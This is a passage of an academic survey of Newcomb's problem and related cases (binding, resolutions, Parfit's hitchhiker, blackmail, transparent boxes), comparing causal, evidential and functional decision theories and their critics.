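Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, describe a player who convinces herself that she will take one box. When the time comes, she reasons that if she was convinced, the predictor must have been too, so she takes both. They think that someone who reasons like this will show signs of it beforehand, which would make her change of mind easy to foresee, so she will find the opaque box empty.

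On Friday, someone might say to an agent who means to keep her resolution, "You're going to take one box, so it must be full. Take both and you'll get $1,001,000." The article *Two-boxing is irrational* answers that she can't rationally aim at that sum, because she is almost certain that if she takes both boxes she will get only $1,000. This is a good answer if the predictor forecasts her final choice. But if it read only her resolution, her chance of a full box is 90% whatever she does on Friday, and taking both would add $1,000.

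Greene gives an everyday example in which the agent is her own predictor. A runner can't face her usual four laps, so she makes a deal with herself to run only three. The deal gets her out of the house only if she expects to stop after three. But she may foresee that once she has run three, running a fourth will seem best. In that case the deal no longer motivates her, and she gets no exercise.

### Bind yourself, or take both

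On Monday, the causal decision theorist can influence the prediction, so she should bind herself to taking one box if she can. If the predictor treats a bound agent as it treats a resolute one, this raises her expected winnings from $101,000 to $900,000, and she could pay almost $799,000 for a way of doing it. (A predictor that looks only for resolutions might not be satisfied. Greene cites McClennen's remark that binding oneself to drink the toxin ensures that one will drink it, but not that one intends to.)

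If she reaches Friday unbound, she can no longer affect what is in the opaque box, and she should take both. Allan Gibbard and William Harper defended this answer in 1978, and Lewis defended it in 1981. They accept that two-boxers usually end up poorer, but they blame the predictor for rewarding irrationality.

That leaves the agent who has notice but no way to bind herself. She would like to resolve on Monday to take one box, but expects to think on Friday that taking both is rational. If this convinces her that she will take both, she can't form the resolution, for the reason Mele gave in the toxin case, and she still expects $101,000.

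Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, distinguishes two kinds of binding. An agent may have an extra act available that takes her straight to the outcome of a whole plan, or she may have the willpower to carry out any plan she makes. The extra act would make agents who always follow standard decision theory richer, but Meacham argues that willpower makes no difference to them. They would follow a plan that agrees with the theory at every step even without willpower, and they can't carry out any other plan and still always follow the theory.

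Schwarz holds that an agent who binds herself turns her future self into an automaton. On Friday she doesn't weigh the options or decide anything; she just carries out the plan she made on Monday. He concludes that a rational agent might end up taking one box but couldn't rationally decide to take it. If so, only the decision she made on Monday needs a justification.

If she had signed a contract to forfeit $2,000 for taking both boxes, she would still have a decision to make on Friday, but she would take one box because of the penalty, not because of her resolution.

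### Is a missing ability to blame?

In 2004, the philosophers Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued that some perfectly rational agents end up badly off only because they can't bind themselves. In one of their examples, which Meacham retells, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, the first being half the apple, the second a quarter, and so on. He offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, finishing within two minutes. To her, each piece is worth the fraction of the apple it makes up, but if she takes infinitely many, she will be expelled from Eden, which is worth −10.

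Eve believes that taking one piece won't affect whether she takes any other. So she is better off taking it, whatever she does about the rest, because one piece can't turn a finite number of pieces into an infinite one. She reasons this way about every piece, takes the whole apple and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If she could bind herself at the start to stop after 100 pieces, she would get almost all of the apple and stay in Eden. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne conclude that she is punished for being unable to bind herself, not for being irrational.

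Meacham generalises this into his Binding Principle: if a decision theory has a counterintuitive result only for agents who can't bind themselves, the result doesn't count against the theory. The principle seems to excuse the causal theorist who learns the rules on Monday, since she would have been rich if she could have bound herself.

It doesn't excuse her in every version of Newcomb's problem, though. In Meacham's version, the predictor made its forecast before the agent was born. Even if she can bind herself to anything she likes, she can't influence that forecast, so as a causal theorist she takes both boxes and can expect only $1,000.

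Evidential decision theorists gain more from the principle. In a 2008 example from Arntzenius, the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the bettor whether she will win it. A causal theorist ignores the prediction, always bets on the Yankees and expects to finish $7 ahead. An evidential theorist always bets on the Red Sox, because winning $2 is better than winning $1 and losing $1 is better than losing $2. She expects to finish $7 behind.

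Two-boxers can use this case to answer "Why ain'cha rich?", since here causal theorists end up richer. But if the evidential theorist could bind herself before hearing any predictions, she would bet on the Yankees too. So anyone who accepts the Binding Principle has to set this case aside, while still counting the version where the prediction is made before birth against causal theorists.

Meacham rejects the principle altogether. Like Greene, he thinks an agent who can bind herself faces a different problem, so the fact that she would have been fine in that situation doesn't make the theory's advice any better in this one. He accepts a weaker excuse, that a theory isn't to blame for a bad result if no theory could have avoided it without binding. But that excuse doesn't help here, because an unbound agent could follow a rule of doing whatever she would have wanted to bind herself to do.

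Greene replies that two-boxers are poor because the predictor foresaw that they would take both boxes, not because they can't bind themselves. An agent who could charm anyone into doing anything would have no trouble with Newcomb's problem, because she could talk the predictor into filling the box. Nobody would conclude from this that ordinary two-boxers are poor because they lack charm, and Greene thinks it is just as wrong to blame their inability to bind themselves.

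He makes a similar reply to Gibbard, Harper and Lewis. The predictor rewards taking one box, however the agent arrives at that choice and whether or not it is rational. A causal theorist who would be tormented by guilt if she broke her resolution can rationally take only the opaque box, and the predictor will probably have filled it. A causal theorist who takes both boxes because of a mistake in her reasoning will probably find the opaque box empty.

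Greene seems right about a predictor that forecasts Friday's choice. If the predictor only reads resolutions, the agent's problem is that she couldn't form one by Tuesday, which is much closer to a missing ability. It doesn't follow in either case that she should take one box on Friday. People can lose money because someone correctly foresaw that they would choose rationally. As Greene recognises, one can keep the standard theory and accept that being rational is sometimes a disadvantage.

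### From the best plan to the act

Gauthier proposed a rule in the 1980s that would make taking one box rational even for an agent who is free to take both. In Greene's restatement, an agent should carry out a plan if following it had the highest expected value at some earlier time. On Monday, the plan to take one box has an expected value of $900,000, compared with $101,000 for the plan to take both, so under this rule she should take one box on Friday.

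A two-boxer agrees that planning to take one box was best, but denies that this makes it rational to take one box. The plan was good on Monday because of its effect on Tuesday's prediction. By Friday the plan has already had that effect, and taking one box can't change the prediction.

Greene also points out that the rule doesn't specify which earlier time counts. On Wednesday, after the prediction, the best plan is to take both boxes, so Gauthier needs a reason for the agent to follow Monday's best plan instead. McClennen's theory supplies one by tying the agent to the moment when she actually made her resolution, which Greene compares to dropping an anchor. Gauthier's later test, based on whether an act is compatible with an earlier commitment that has paid off, would also favour Monday's plan. But someone who doubts that plans have such authority will ask why the agent shouldn't abandon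 her resolution once the prediction has been made.

Simon Burgess (2004) divides the problem into two stages, before and after the predictor has all the information it will use. In the first stage, he argues, the agent can influence the prediction and should commit to taking one box. He accepts that someone who reaches the second stage without a commitment should take both, but he thinks this matters little because the first stage determines who gets the million. Two-boxers can agree with most of this, and would object only to the further claim that a non-binding commitment gives the agent a reason to leave $1,000 behind in the second stage.

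### Spohn's early decision

Spohn defended two-boxing from 1978 onwards and later changed his mind. Unusually, he tries to justify one-boxing within causal decision theory. In *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations*, he proposes that an agent should reflect on her own decisions as part of the causal order. She usually treats her act as the start of a causal chain and asks what will follow from it. But her act also has causes, including her decision, and the decision may have effects besides the act.

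According to Viger and colleagues' summary, Spohn applies this to Newcomb's problem by placing the decision at the time of the predictor's interview, where it causes both the prediction and the later act. Deciding at that point to take one box makes the predictor likely to fill it, so a causal theorist can approve of the decision for the usual reason, that it has good results.

He places the decision before the prediction to avoid a problem. Suppose an earlier trait, such as the agent's temperament, caused both the prediction and her decision. If she could tell which way she was inclined, she would already know everything she could learn about that trait from her choice, so choosing one box would give her no further reason to expect a million. This problem doesn't arise if the decision is itself the common cause.

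Two-boxers would deny that the agent has finished deciding by Tuesday. With advance notice, she may well have made up her mind on Monday, and that decision may well have affected the box. But if she is still free on Friday, she can decide again, too late to affect anything on Tuesday. If she can't decide again, she is bound, and nobody disputes that an agent should bind herself if she can.

Spohn introduces a new kind of equilibrium to extend his argument to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose Hume's two farmers choose at the same time whether to help each other. As before, each gains 6 if the other helps him and loses 2 by helping. In a Nash equilibrium, each farmer treats the probability that the other helps as fixed, so refusing is always better by 2.

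In what Spohn calls a dependency equilibrium, that probability may vary with the farmer's own act. Let it be s if he helps and t if he refuses. Helping is then worth 6s − 2 and refusing 6t, so helping is at least as good whenever s is greater than t by a third or more. More precisely, a dependency equilibrium is a joint probability distribution over the two farmers' acts. Any act to which it gives a positive probability must have the highest expected value for the farmer who does it, conditional on his doing it. If both are certain to help, s is 1, and this is an equilibrium as long as t is no higher than two thirds. (When an act has no chance of occurring, Spohn defines the conditional probabilities by considering distributions that give it a smaller and smaller chance.)

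Spohn admits that this looks causally impossible. One farmer's choice might depend on the other's, but the two choices can't depend on each other, so he dismissed the idea when he first had it, in 1982. In his later reflections about decisions, he tries to explain how the farmers' choices could be linked without a causal loop. A two-boxer can accept such a link and still object to how Spohn uses it. Even if something in the past has made the two farmers alike, one farmer's refusal today won't make the other any less likely to help.

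### The golfer's follow-through

Viger and colleagues agree with Spohn's advice but would rather not put the decision at a single moment. They describe it as a process that begins with the interview and ends with the choice. Their argument goes like this:

1. A person is rational when her beliefs, desires and intentions mostly fit together, and a decision is rational only if it fits with them.
2. The predictor's success isn't luck, so it must be picking up signs of the process that will lead to her choice.
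3. Her state of mind therefore causes both the prediction and the choice.
4. So if she is rational, her choice isn't independent of what is in the box, and she should take one box.

They compare the process to a golf swing. The ball has already left the club when the golfer follows through, so the follow-through can't affect its flight. Yet golfers who don't follow through hit poor shots, because they can't perform the first part of the swing properly without the rest. Suppose a golfer with a strained shoulder reasons by dominance that following through won't improve her shot, whether she has hit the ball well or badly. She therefore plans to stop as soon as the club has struck the ball, and she keeps hitting bad shots.

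This illustrates well why nobody can plan to resolve and then defect, but it is less helpful about what to do on Friday. Suppose the golfer swings without reservation and feels a sharp pain just after the ball has gone. She should stop swinging if she can. A two-boxer would likewise say that an agent who sincerely resolved on Monday to take one box should take both on Friday if she finds that she can.

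Viger and colleagues deny that such an agent would gain by taking both boxes. They think that if a one-boxer who won the million had taken both, she would have got $1,000 and not $1,001,000, because her state of mind would have had to be different from the start and the predictor would have noticed. Lewis instead assessed such claims by keeping the past as it was and imagining a tiny miracle just before the choice. Viger and colleagues object that this miracle would make the agent act against her own psychological history, so her choice would be irrational. They add a dilemma that they credit to Terence Horgan. If the miracle also changes the prediction, the opaque box is empty. If it doesn't, the predictor is wrong, which conflicts with its record.

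Two-boxers can accept the second half of the dilemma. A predictor that is right nine times in ten is sometimes wrong, and this imagined case would be one of its mistakes. They reject the fourth step above if "isn't independent" means that the contents of the box would have been different had the agent chosen differently on Friday. A common cause doesn't guarantee that, just as Nozick's man can't rid himself of a fatal gene by choosing baseball. Viger and colleagues could reply that the predictor, unlike the gene, responds to how the agent reasons. That is a real difference, but the agent still can't change the contents on Friday.

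Coherence alone also doesn't seem to favour one box. A woman who has always intended to take both boxes, and then takes both, is as coherent as anyone. The argument is more persuasive for someone who resolved on Monday to take one. She knew then that the box's contents would be fixed by Friday, so by Friday she has learned nothing that would explain a change of mind. A two-boxer has to say that her resolution was mistaken about what to do on Friday, even though making it was very profitable.

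Viger and colleagues also offer a variation in which a player can take the million and go home, or first take $1,000 from the other box. Lifting that box's lid has a 99% chance of opening a trap door through which the million disappears. They suspect few two-boxers would lift the lid. They are surely right, but here lifting the lid can cause the player to lose the million, so causal decision theorists have their usual reason not to lift it.

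### What is the two-boxer trying to achieve?

*Two-boxing is irrational* instead considers what an agent could be aiming for once she has decided to take both boxes but has not yet done so. Her aim can't be to get as much money as possible, since she believes that she will get $1,000 if she takes both and a million if she takes one. Nor can it be to get more than nothing, because she expects to achieve that by taking one box too. She can only say that she wants to get more than she would get if she took one.

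The article holds that an aim of this kind, which refers to what would have happened otherwise, can justify an act only by producing an ordinary aim. Its example is a businessman who wants to do better in every deal than his rival would have done in his place. He can make $900,000 easily, $2 million with effort or $3 million dishonestly. He believes his rival would have made $1 million, so he has the ordinary aim of making more than that, which rules out the easy deal. The two-boxer's comparison gives her no such aim. She thinks the opaque box is empty and that taking only that box would therefore get her nothing, so her ordinary aim would have to be getting more than nothing. But she also believes that if she does take only that box, she will find $1 million in it.

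A two-boxer has to reject the principle about aims or show that she satisfies it. She might say that she wants the contents of both boxes, whatever they are. That seems to be an ordinary aim, and taking both boxes is the only way to achieve it. Her opponent could answer that she wants the contents only for the money, and that she expects to get less money by taking both boxes. They are then back to the original dispute between evidential and causal decision theory.

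### The agent who had no notice

Now suppose the agent first hears of the game on Friday, after the predictor has made its prediction. She has no resolution to keep. Greene notes that McClennen's theory then recommends taking both boxes, as the standard theory does. Burgess's first stage has passed without her knowing about it. Gauthier's rule can still recommend taking one box, but only if a plan she never had a chance to consider can guide her.

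One response is for everyone to turn themselves now into people who would take one box without thinking if they ever faced the choice. Schwarz calls this pre-emptive binding and attributes the idea to Spohn. Schwarz doubts that it would be worthwhile, since one could just as well meet a predictor who rewards two-boxers. Also, someone who hasn't done this beforehand can't do it on Friday in time to influence the prediction.

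Spohn also suggests that a rational person needs no separate act of commitment. According to Viger and colleagues, he thinks she is "decided early enough to one-box, simply by being rational", and that the predictor sees this in her. He concedes that it sounds strange to say someone was committed all along to something she had never thought about, and that this may be the weak part of his account. Viger and colleagues hope to make it less strange by treating the decision as a process that begins at the interview and continues until she chooses. She may change her mind several times, and it may be that only the predictor knows where the process is leading.

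They agree, however, that the advice differs for a substitute. Suppose the agent falls ill just before the show, and a friend whom the predictor has never examined takes her place. The friend should take both boxes and hope the agent was a firm one-boxer. The friend faces the same two boxes, and nothing either woman does on Friday can change their contents. A two-boxer will ask why the agent, if she recovers in time, should leave behind $1,000 that her friend would have been right to take. Viger and colleagues would answer that the agent's choice, unlike her friend's, comes from the state of mind the predictor examined.

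## Should an agent keep to the plan when it can see that the money is there?

In the open version of Newcomb's problem, the agent chooses after learning what the predictor has done. Allan Gibbard and William Harper described a variant in which she takes whatever is in the opaque box, then decides whether to take the $1,000 as well. In another variant, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts a million dollars in the second box only if it predicts that she will leave the $1,000 when she sees the million.

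Suppose she sees the million. Taking both boxes gives her $1,001,000 and taking one gives her $1,000,000, so she can compare them without probabilities. Most people who write about this version think she should take both. Many of the one-boxers in Schwarz's undergraduate class disagreed. After some discussion, they accepted that their reasons for taking one box also applied when both boxes were transparent.

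### A lift out of the desert

A well-known example from Derek Parfit has the same structure. His car breaks down in the desert at midnight. If the only other driver nearby takes him home, he will owe her a large reward, which he can't pay until they arrive. He can't lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) assign numbers to the case in *Functional Decision Theory*. The driver wants $1,000 from a cash machine in the city and has no way to enforce the deal. She detects lies with 99% accuracy. The hitchhiker cares only about surviving and keeping his money, and for him dying in the desert is as bad as losing $1,000,000. If we count death as 0, reaching the city is worth 1,000,000 to him when he keeps his money and 999,000 when he pays.

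Once he is in the city, he should not pay according to causal decision theory, because paying would bring him no benefit. Evidential decision theory has the same implication. In the desert, learning that he was going to pay would have been good news, since it would have made a rescue likely. Now he already knows that he is safe, so if he learns that he is going to pay, he learns only that he will be $1,000 poorer.

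If the hitchhiker can foresee in the desert that he won't pay, he can't honestly say that he will, and the driver will probably leave him there. Hitchhikers who would pay can expect 0.99 × 999,000 = 989,010, and those who wouldn't can expect 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000. Greene says that Gibbard and Harper used the open version of Newcomb's problem to defend two-boxing against "Why ain'cha rich?", since evidential decision theorists can end up poor in that version too.

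An unselfish agent can face the hitchhiker's problem too. In Greene's example, a psychologist offers to give $1,000 to a good charity, and has already given it $1,000,000 if he predicted that the agent would refuse the offer. A utilitarian who judges each act by its consequences accepts. The psychologist probably predicted this, in which case the charity gets only $1,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that some philosophers would pay the driver in the hitchhiker's case but take both transparent boxes, although the two cases are equivalent. They suspect that these philosophers choose differently because death in the desert is vivid in one case and the abandoned $1,000 is vivid in the other, or because cheating someone who saved your life seems wrong. If gratitude explains the difference, the hitchhiker's case supports taking one box less than it appears to, because the hitchhiker is supposed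 to feel no gratitude.

### The same advice with the box open or shut

Greene thinks a satisfactory decision theory must give the same advice in a Newcomb problem whether the opaque box is open or closed. Causal decision theory meets this requirement because it recommends taking both boxes in either case. Evidential decision theory fails it because it recommends taking only the opaque box when that box is closed, but both boxes once the agent has looked inside, whatever she saw.

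Greene argues this can't be right. Before looking, the agent knows that the box is either full or empty and that nothing she does now will change the chance of either. She also knows that, under evidential decision theory, she should take both boxes if she knew it was full or if she knew it was empty. It is hard to see how taking one box could be better merely because she hasn't looked.

The failure can also be expensive. An evidential decision theorist who will see inside the box will take both boxes, and a 99% accurate predictor will almost certainly foresee this, so she can expect only $11,000. If she could put on a blindfold before the prediction, she would take one box and could expect $990,000, so she should be willing to pay up to $979,000 for the blindfold. Yudkowsky and Soares find it alarming that a rational agent should pay to avoid accurate information.

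An evidential decision theorist could object that Greene's argument relies on a causal idea. She agrees that her choice can't change what is in a closed box, but she doesn't think this settles what to do. This is a fair reply, but it is still embarrassing that she would pay for the blindfold. Greene's requirement doesn't favour causal decision theory over a theory that recommends one box in both versions, and several philosophers have tried to construct such a theory.

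### Judging the policy first

On these theories, an agent should do what the best policy or disposition prescribes. Schwarz mentions Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory as an example. As Schwarz describes such theories, the agent chooses an act because agents who do well in her situation are disposed to choose it. People who do well in Newcomb's problem are disposed to take one box, so she takes one box too.

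Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory, which he formulates without endorsing, has the agent choose a comprehensive strategy. This is a function that assigns one of the available acts to every decision problem she might face. As Greene presents it, the value of a strategy S is

CoEU(S) = Σ ic(w : S) × u(w)

Here w ranges over the ways the world could be, and u(w) is how good each one is according to the agent. The term ic(w : S) is the probability of w on the supposition that she follows strategy S, judged by her initial credences (the degrees of belief she started with). The colon can be read either causally or evidentially. A hitchhiker who ranks strategies this way ignores that he is already in the city, and finds that strategies on which he pays do better.

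Greene's objection applies if the initial credences are what the hitchhiker would believe with no evidence. He then doesn't know the date, so he must give some probability to the driver's having already made her forecast, in which case a strategy of paying can't get him rescued. Let a be his initial probability that her forecast is still to come. If the driver's forecasts are nearly perfect, the theory recommends paying only if 1,000,000 × a is more than the payment. He should pay $1,000 if a is above 0.001, but if a is 0.5, he should refuse to pay $600,000. So the advice depends on how early in history the driver makes her forecast, which seems arbitrary. Greene allows that the problem may disappear if the initial credences belong to an ideal agent who knows the date.

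Under Greene's own theory, inceptive maximization, the agent carries out the plan that would have had the highest expected value at the beginning. Greene prefers to take "the beginning" as the beginning of everything, because it would be odd for the advice to depend on whether a prediction was made just before or just after the agent's birth.

The fact that a plan looked best at some earlier moment isn't enough to justify keeping to it. Suppose a psychologist gives an agent $1,000,000,000 if she predicts that he will accept $1,000. Later, a second psychologist gives him $1,000,000 if she predicts that he will refuse the $1,000. Both are right 90% of the time. Between the two predictions, refusing looks best. Before the first, accepting has an expected value of about $900 million and refusing about $101 million. Greene's theory gives the sensible answer, which is to accept, because it evaluates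 the plans from a point before both predictions.

The theory doesn't require the agent to keep to a plan regardless of what she learns. If the hitchhiker discovers in the city that the driver had only been guessing, he can keep his money, because paying a driver who guesses would never have been a good plan.

### Which output would be best?

Yudkowsky and Soares treat a decision as the output of a fixed procedure that turns an agent's beliefs, aims and observations into an act. In functional decision theory, the agent asks which output of this procedure would have the best results.

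Yudkowsky and Soares explain subjunctive dependence with two calculators on opposite sides of the world, both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but both display 7336 because they are computing the same sum. If we imagine that the sum came to something else, we should imagine both displays changing. Similarly, when an agent imagines her decision procedure giving a different output, she should imagine that a predictor with an accurate model of her made a different forecast. Correlation alone is not enough for subjunctive dependence. If both calculators happen to be pink, imagining that one was green gives us no reason to imagine that the other was too.

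Functional decision theory can therefore recommend taking one box without recommending every act that would be good news. In a case much like Nozick's fatal gene, a lesion causes both lung cancer and a love of smoking, but smoking itself is harmless. A functional decision theorist who enjoys smoking will smoke, because no prediction of her decision caused the lesion.

The formula is

FDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a of E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

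P stands for the agent's probabilities, G for a diagram of what depends on what, and x for what she has observed. V is the value of the outcome, and E(V | …) is its expected value given whatever follows the bar. The "do" instruction sets one item in the diagram to a chosen value, recalculates everything that depends on it and leaves the rest unchanged. "Argmax" picks the act a with the highest result.

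The causal decision theorist's formula is similar:

CDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a of E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

The causal decision theorist intervenes on her physical act and takes her observation x as given. The functional decision theorist intervenes on the output her procedure gives after observing x. She uses x only to identify that output, and she doesn't rule out cases in which she would have observed something else.

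The hitchhiker applies the formula like this:

1. He is in the city, so x is "I have arrived". He considers what his procedure outputs after that observation.
2. In his diagram, this output affects two things. One is whether he pays if he gets to the city, and the other is the driver's forecast, which determines whether he gets there.
3. He sets the output to "pay". With probability 0.99 the driver foresees this and takes him, and he pays, which is worth 999,000. With probability 0.01 she misjudges him and he dies, which is worth 0. The expected value is 989,010.
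4. He sets the output to "keep the money". With probability 0.99 she foresees this and leaves him, which is worth 0. With probability 0.01 she takes him by mistake and he keeps everything, which is worth 1,000,000. The expected value is 10,000.
5. He compares 989,010 with 10,000, and pays.

The fourth step looks strange because a man standing in the city gives a 99% chance to being left in the desert. He imagines the desert only to compare the two outputs. He doesn't believe that he is there, or that paying sends a signal into the past. Paying is better even if the driver's predictions are only slightly better than chance. If she is right with probability p, paying is better when 999,000p is more than 1,000,000(1 − p), which means p must be above about 0.50025.

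The calculation for two transparent boxes has one more branch, because an agent who sees an empty box can still take the $1,000 from the other. Assuming she would take it, the output "take one box on seeing the million" is worth $990,010 and the output "take both" is worth $11,000.

### Commitment without a rope

A causal decision theorist would gladly bind himself to paying before the driver decided. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a functional decision theorist gets the same benefit without a binding device, because he already does what he would have wanted to bind himself to do. Unlike McClennen's resolute planner, he doesn't need advance notice. He also keeps his power to defect, since the hitchhiker can still walk past the cash machine. Two farmers who submit programs to act for them have no such choice left.

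Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it must also be rational to behave predictably as though one had done so. They add that, according to causal decision theory itself, an agent who has the chance should turn herself into someone who reasons differently about future predictions but still takes both boxes when the prediction has already been made. Simon Burgess and James Joyce accept that this is rational. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a theory is a poor candidate for the correct one if it implies that people should stop using it. Parfit would not have been troubled by this, because he held against Gauthier that it can be rational to acquire a disposition but irrational to act on it.

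The benefit goes only to someone whose reasoning the driver could take into account. Suppose a causal decision theorist gets a lift because the driver misjudges him, then converts to functional decision theory during the ride, which the driver did not foresee. Paying will now cost him $1,000, and his decision to pay played no part in his rescue.

Yudkowsky and Soares also apply functional decision theory to a person who has to cooperate with herself over time. She values getting fit at $1,000,000, which would take a few dozen visits to the gym, and she values skipping today's visit at $1,000. A causal decision theorist may reason that going today is neither necessary nor sufficient for going later, and so skip every visit. A functional decision theorist sees that next week's decision will be just like this week's, so she should expect to make the same choice both times, and she goes. This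 reasoning can take the place of a resolution, but only while the weeks are alike. If she has a cold today, she can skip the gym without concluding anything about next week.

### A demon who rewards two-boxers

Schwarz doubts that people disposed to take one box do better in general. In a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge, the agent again faces a transparent box with $1,000 and an opaque box, but a demon has tried to find out what she would do in the original Newcomb's problem. It put a million dollars in the opaque box if it concluded that she would take both boxes there, and nothing if it concluded that she would take one.

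Everyone, including functional decision theorists, should take both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge. If the demon predicts correctly, people who would take one box in the original problem leave with $1,000, and people who would take both leave with $1,001,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares had already granted that a mind reader could reward people for being two-boxers, and that no theory does best in every possible situation. They claim only that theirs does at least as well as its rivals in "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in the problem at hand. Newcomb's Revenge is unfair by this standard because the demon pays for behaviour in a different problem.

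Schwarz doesn't see why his case is any less fair than the original. In both, the demon rewards a disposition the agent already has, and nothing she does on the day can change what is in the box. The cases do seem to differ, since Newcomb's predictor at least responds to what she will do with the boxes in front of her. But a two-boxer will say that this difference doesn't help someone choosing after the prediction. So the appeal to fairness is unlikely to persuade anyone who isn't already sympathetic to one-boxing.

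A fair problem is also hard to define. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a game that penalises anyone who acts as a copy of a functional decision theorist would. The penalty depends only on what the players do, but the functional decision theorist always loses, while other agents may win. The game seems rigged against her. To compare the theories properly, we would have to set each agent against a copy of herself, and Yudkowsky and Soares have no general method for converting problems in this way.

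Another reply to Schwarz is that his demon is rare. A reader of his blog argued that people constantly judge each other's character to decide how far to trust one another, which resembles Newcomb's problem. Hardly anyone, the reader added, rewards people for being untrustworthy. Schwarz answered that real people also care about others, their own integrity and their reputation. If so, many everyday cases of trust are not Newcomb problems, because the person already prefers to honor the trust.

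The frequency of each problem does matter to which disposition an agent should have. Suppose an agent will face one of the two problems, each with a perfect predictor, and the probability of facing the original is n. A one-boxing disposition is worth 1,000,000n + 1,000(1 − n), and a two-boxing disposition is worth 1,000n + 1,001,000(1 − n). The one-boxing disposition is better if n is above about 0.50025.

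A functional decision theorist who knew she would face both problems could take this into account, because her output in the original problem affects both forecasts. She would get $1,001,000 in total by one-boxing in the original problem and $1,002,000 by two-boxing, so by her own formula she should take both boxes. Schwarz's case therefore counts more against the general claim that one-boxers do better than against the formula.

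### When the predictor slips

Keeping to a good policy costs the hitchhiker only $1,000, and the policy saved his life. In other cases, keeping to a good policy can be ruinous. Chappell's *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* adapts an example from Parfit. Tom always carries out his threats, even when doing so harms him, and people can see this. He straps on a bomb and threatens to blow up himself and his neighbour Joe unless Joe shines his shoes. Joe shines them, then takes a pill that makes him ignore all threats. Tom can see the change and leaves Joe alone until a mental glitch leads him to threaten Joe again. Joe ignores the threat, and both die. Taking the pill was a good idea, but ignoring that particular threat looks disastrously foolish.

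Yudkowsky and Soares accept a similar result in a blackmail case. A blackmailer has information that would cost her and the agent $1,000,000 each if it came out. She can start a computer program that will publish it unless the agent sends her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she can't stop the program once it is running. She starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay.

An agent who receives the letter can pay $1,000 or lose $1,000,000, so causal and evidential decision theorists both pay, and blackmailers pick them as victims. A functional decision theorist refuses, so a blackmailer who never makes mistakes never sends her a letter. If the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of those who would refuse, refusing has an expected cost of 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900, which is less than $1,000. So the functional decision theorist refuses even after receiving the letter, although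 she knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake and that refusing will cost her a million dollars. She would pay only if the error rate were above 0.1%.

Imagine 10,000 people who would refuse to pay and 10,000 who would pay. Nine of the refusers get letters and lose $9 million in total, while all the payers get letters and lose $10 million in total. Before anyone knows who will get a letter, it is better to be a refuser. But each of the nine knows she has received one, and paying would save her $999,000 without exposing any other refuser to blackmail.

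Functional decision theorists answer that if refusers reasoned this way on receiving a letter, the blackmailer would foresee it and blackmail all of them. That explains why it is good to be someone who refuses, but Parfit and Gauthier disagreed about whether it also gives the woman with the letter a reason to refuse. Under Gauthier's 1994 test, she could even pay, since refusing leaves her far worse off than if she had never had the policy. Functional decision theory is closer to the view he had given up, that someone who had good reason to make a threat should carry it out.

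A commenter on Chappell's post replied that theories of this kind are meant for situations where the world responds only to what an agent would do, not why. This is a reasonable answer to stories about demons who torture people for being rational, which Chappell also discusses. It doesn't help with Joe, because Tom was responding to what Joe would do and got it wrong once.

### What if the procedure had given another answer?

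To apply the formula, the agent has to suppose that her decision procedure gives an output that it may not give. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, explains why this is peculiar. Call the procedure f and the situation x, and suppose that f(x) = b. A fixed procedure always gives the same output for the same input, so f(x) could no more have been c than 6288 + 1048 could have been 3159. But to evaluate c, the agent has to work out what would follow if f(x) were c.

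Topper thinks every theory has to deal with acts that an agent's procedure will not choose, because any agent who compares her options considers such acts. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about causal decision theory. In a world where the past fixes everything, a causal decision theorist can perform only one act, yet she imagines performing others. They also note that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproven conjecture were false, even though that supposition may prove contradictory.

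These replies show that the supposition isn't absurd, but functional decision theorists still have a harder task than causal decision theorists, who can use Judea Pearl's methods for working out from observations and experiments what causes what. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has an equivalent method for working out what depends on the output of a procedure. The formula takes the diagram G as given, and they call the lack of a way to construct it perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

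*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) applies a different theory, using a program that chooses among policies by their worst-case expected reward. In the closed version, with $1 in the visible box and up to $10 in the other, the program took one box when the predictor's accuracy was above 0.55 and both when it was below. But this experiment also takes the dependence as given. The program was given the exact relationship between its policy and the forecast, so the test doesn't show how an agent could discover this for itself.

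Under functional decision theory, whether the hitchhiker should pay depends on how the driver predicted that he would. Suppose one driver questions him closely and works out how he will reason in the city. Another ignores what he says and gives lifts only to people with old cars, having noticed that they nearly always pay. Both are right 99% of the time. By the distinction between predictors and lesions, the first driver's forecast depends on the hitchhiker's decision procedure and the second's doesn't, so he should pay the first and not the second. Parfit's driver, who relies on a blush, is harder to classify. The blush shows what the hitchhiker expects to do, which probably depends on how he makes decisions, but it may also show how nervous he is. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an imperfect model weakens the dependence without removing it, but their theory doesn't yet include a way to measure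 how much remains.

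## If the predictor is never wrong, is defection still possible?

It is hard to measure how closely an imperfect forecast depends on an agent's choice, but a predictor that makes no mistakes seems simpler. Suppose again that 1,000 people play Newcomb's game and 900 of them take one box, but this time the predictor is right about everybody. It fills the opaque box for those 900 and nobody else. Nobody takes both boxes when the opaque one is full, so the $1,001,000 cell of the table is now empty. One might conclude that none of the 900 could have taken both boxes.

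### Will not and cannot

That conclusion relies on confusing two claims:

- Necessarily, if the predictor correctly foresaw that she would take one box, she takes one box.
- If the predictor correctly foresaw that she would take one box, she necessarily takes one box.

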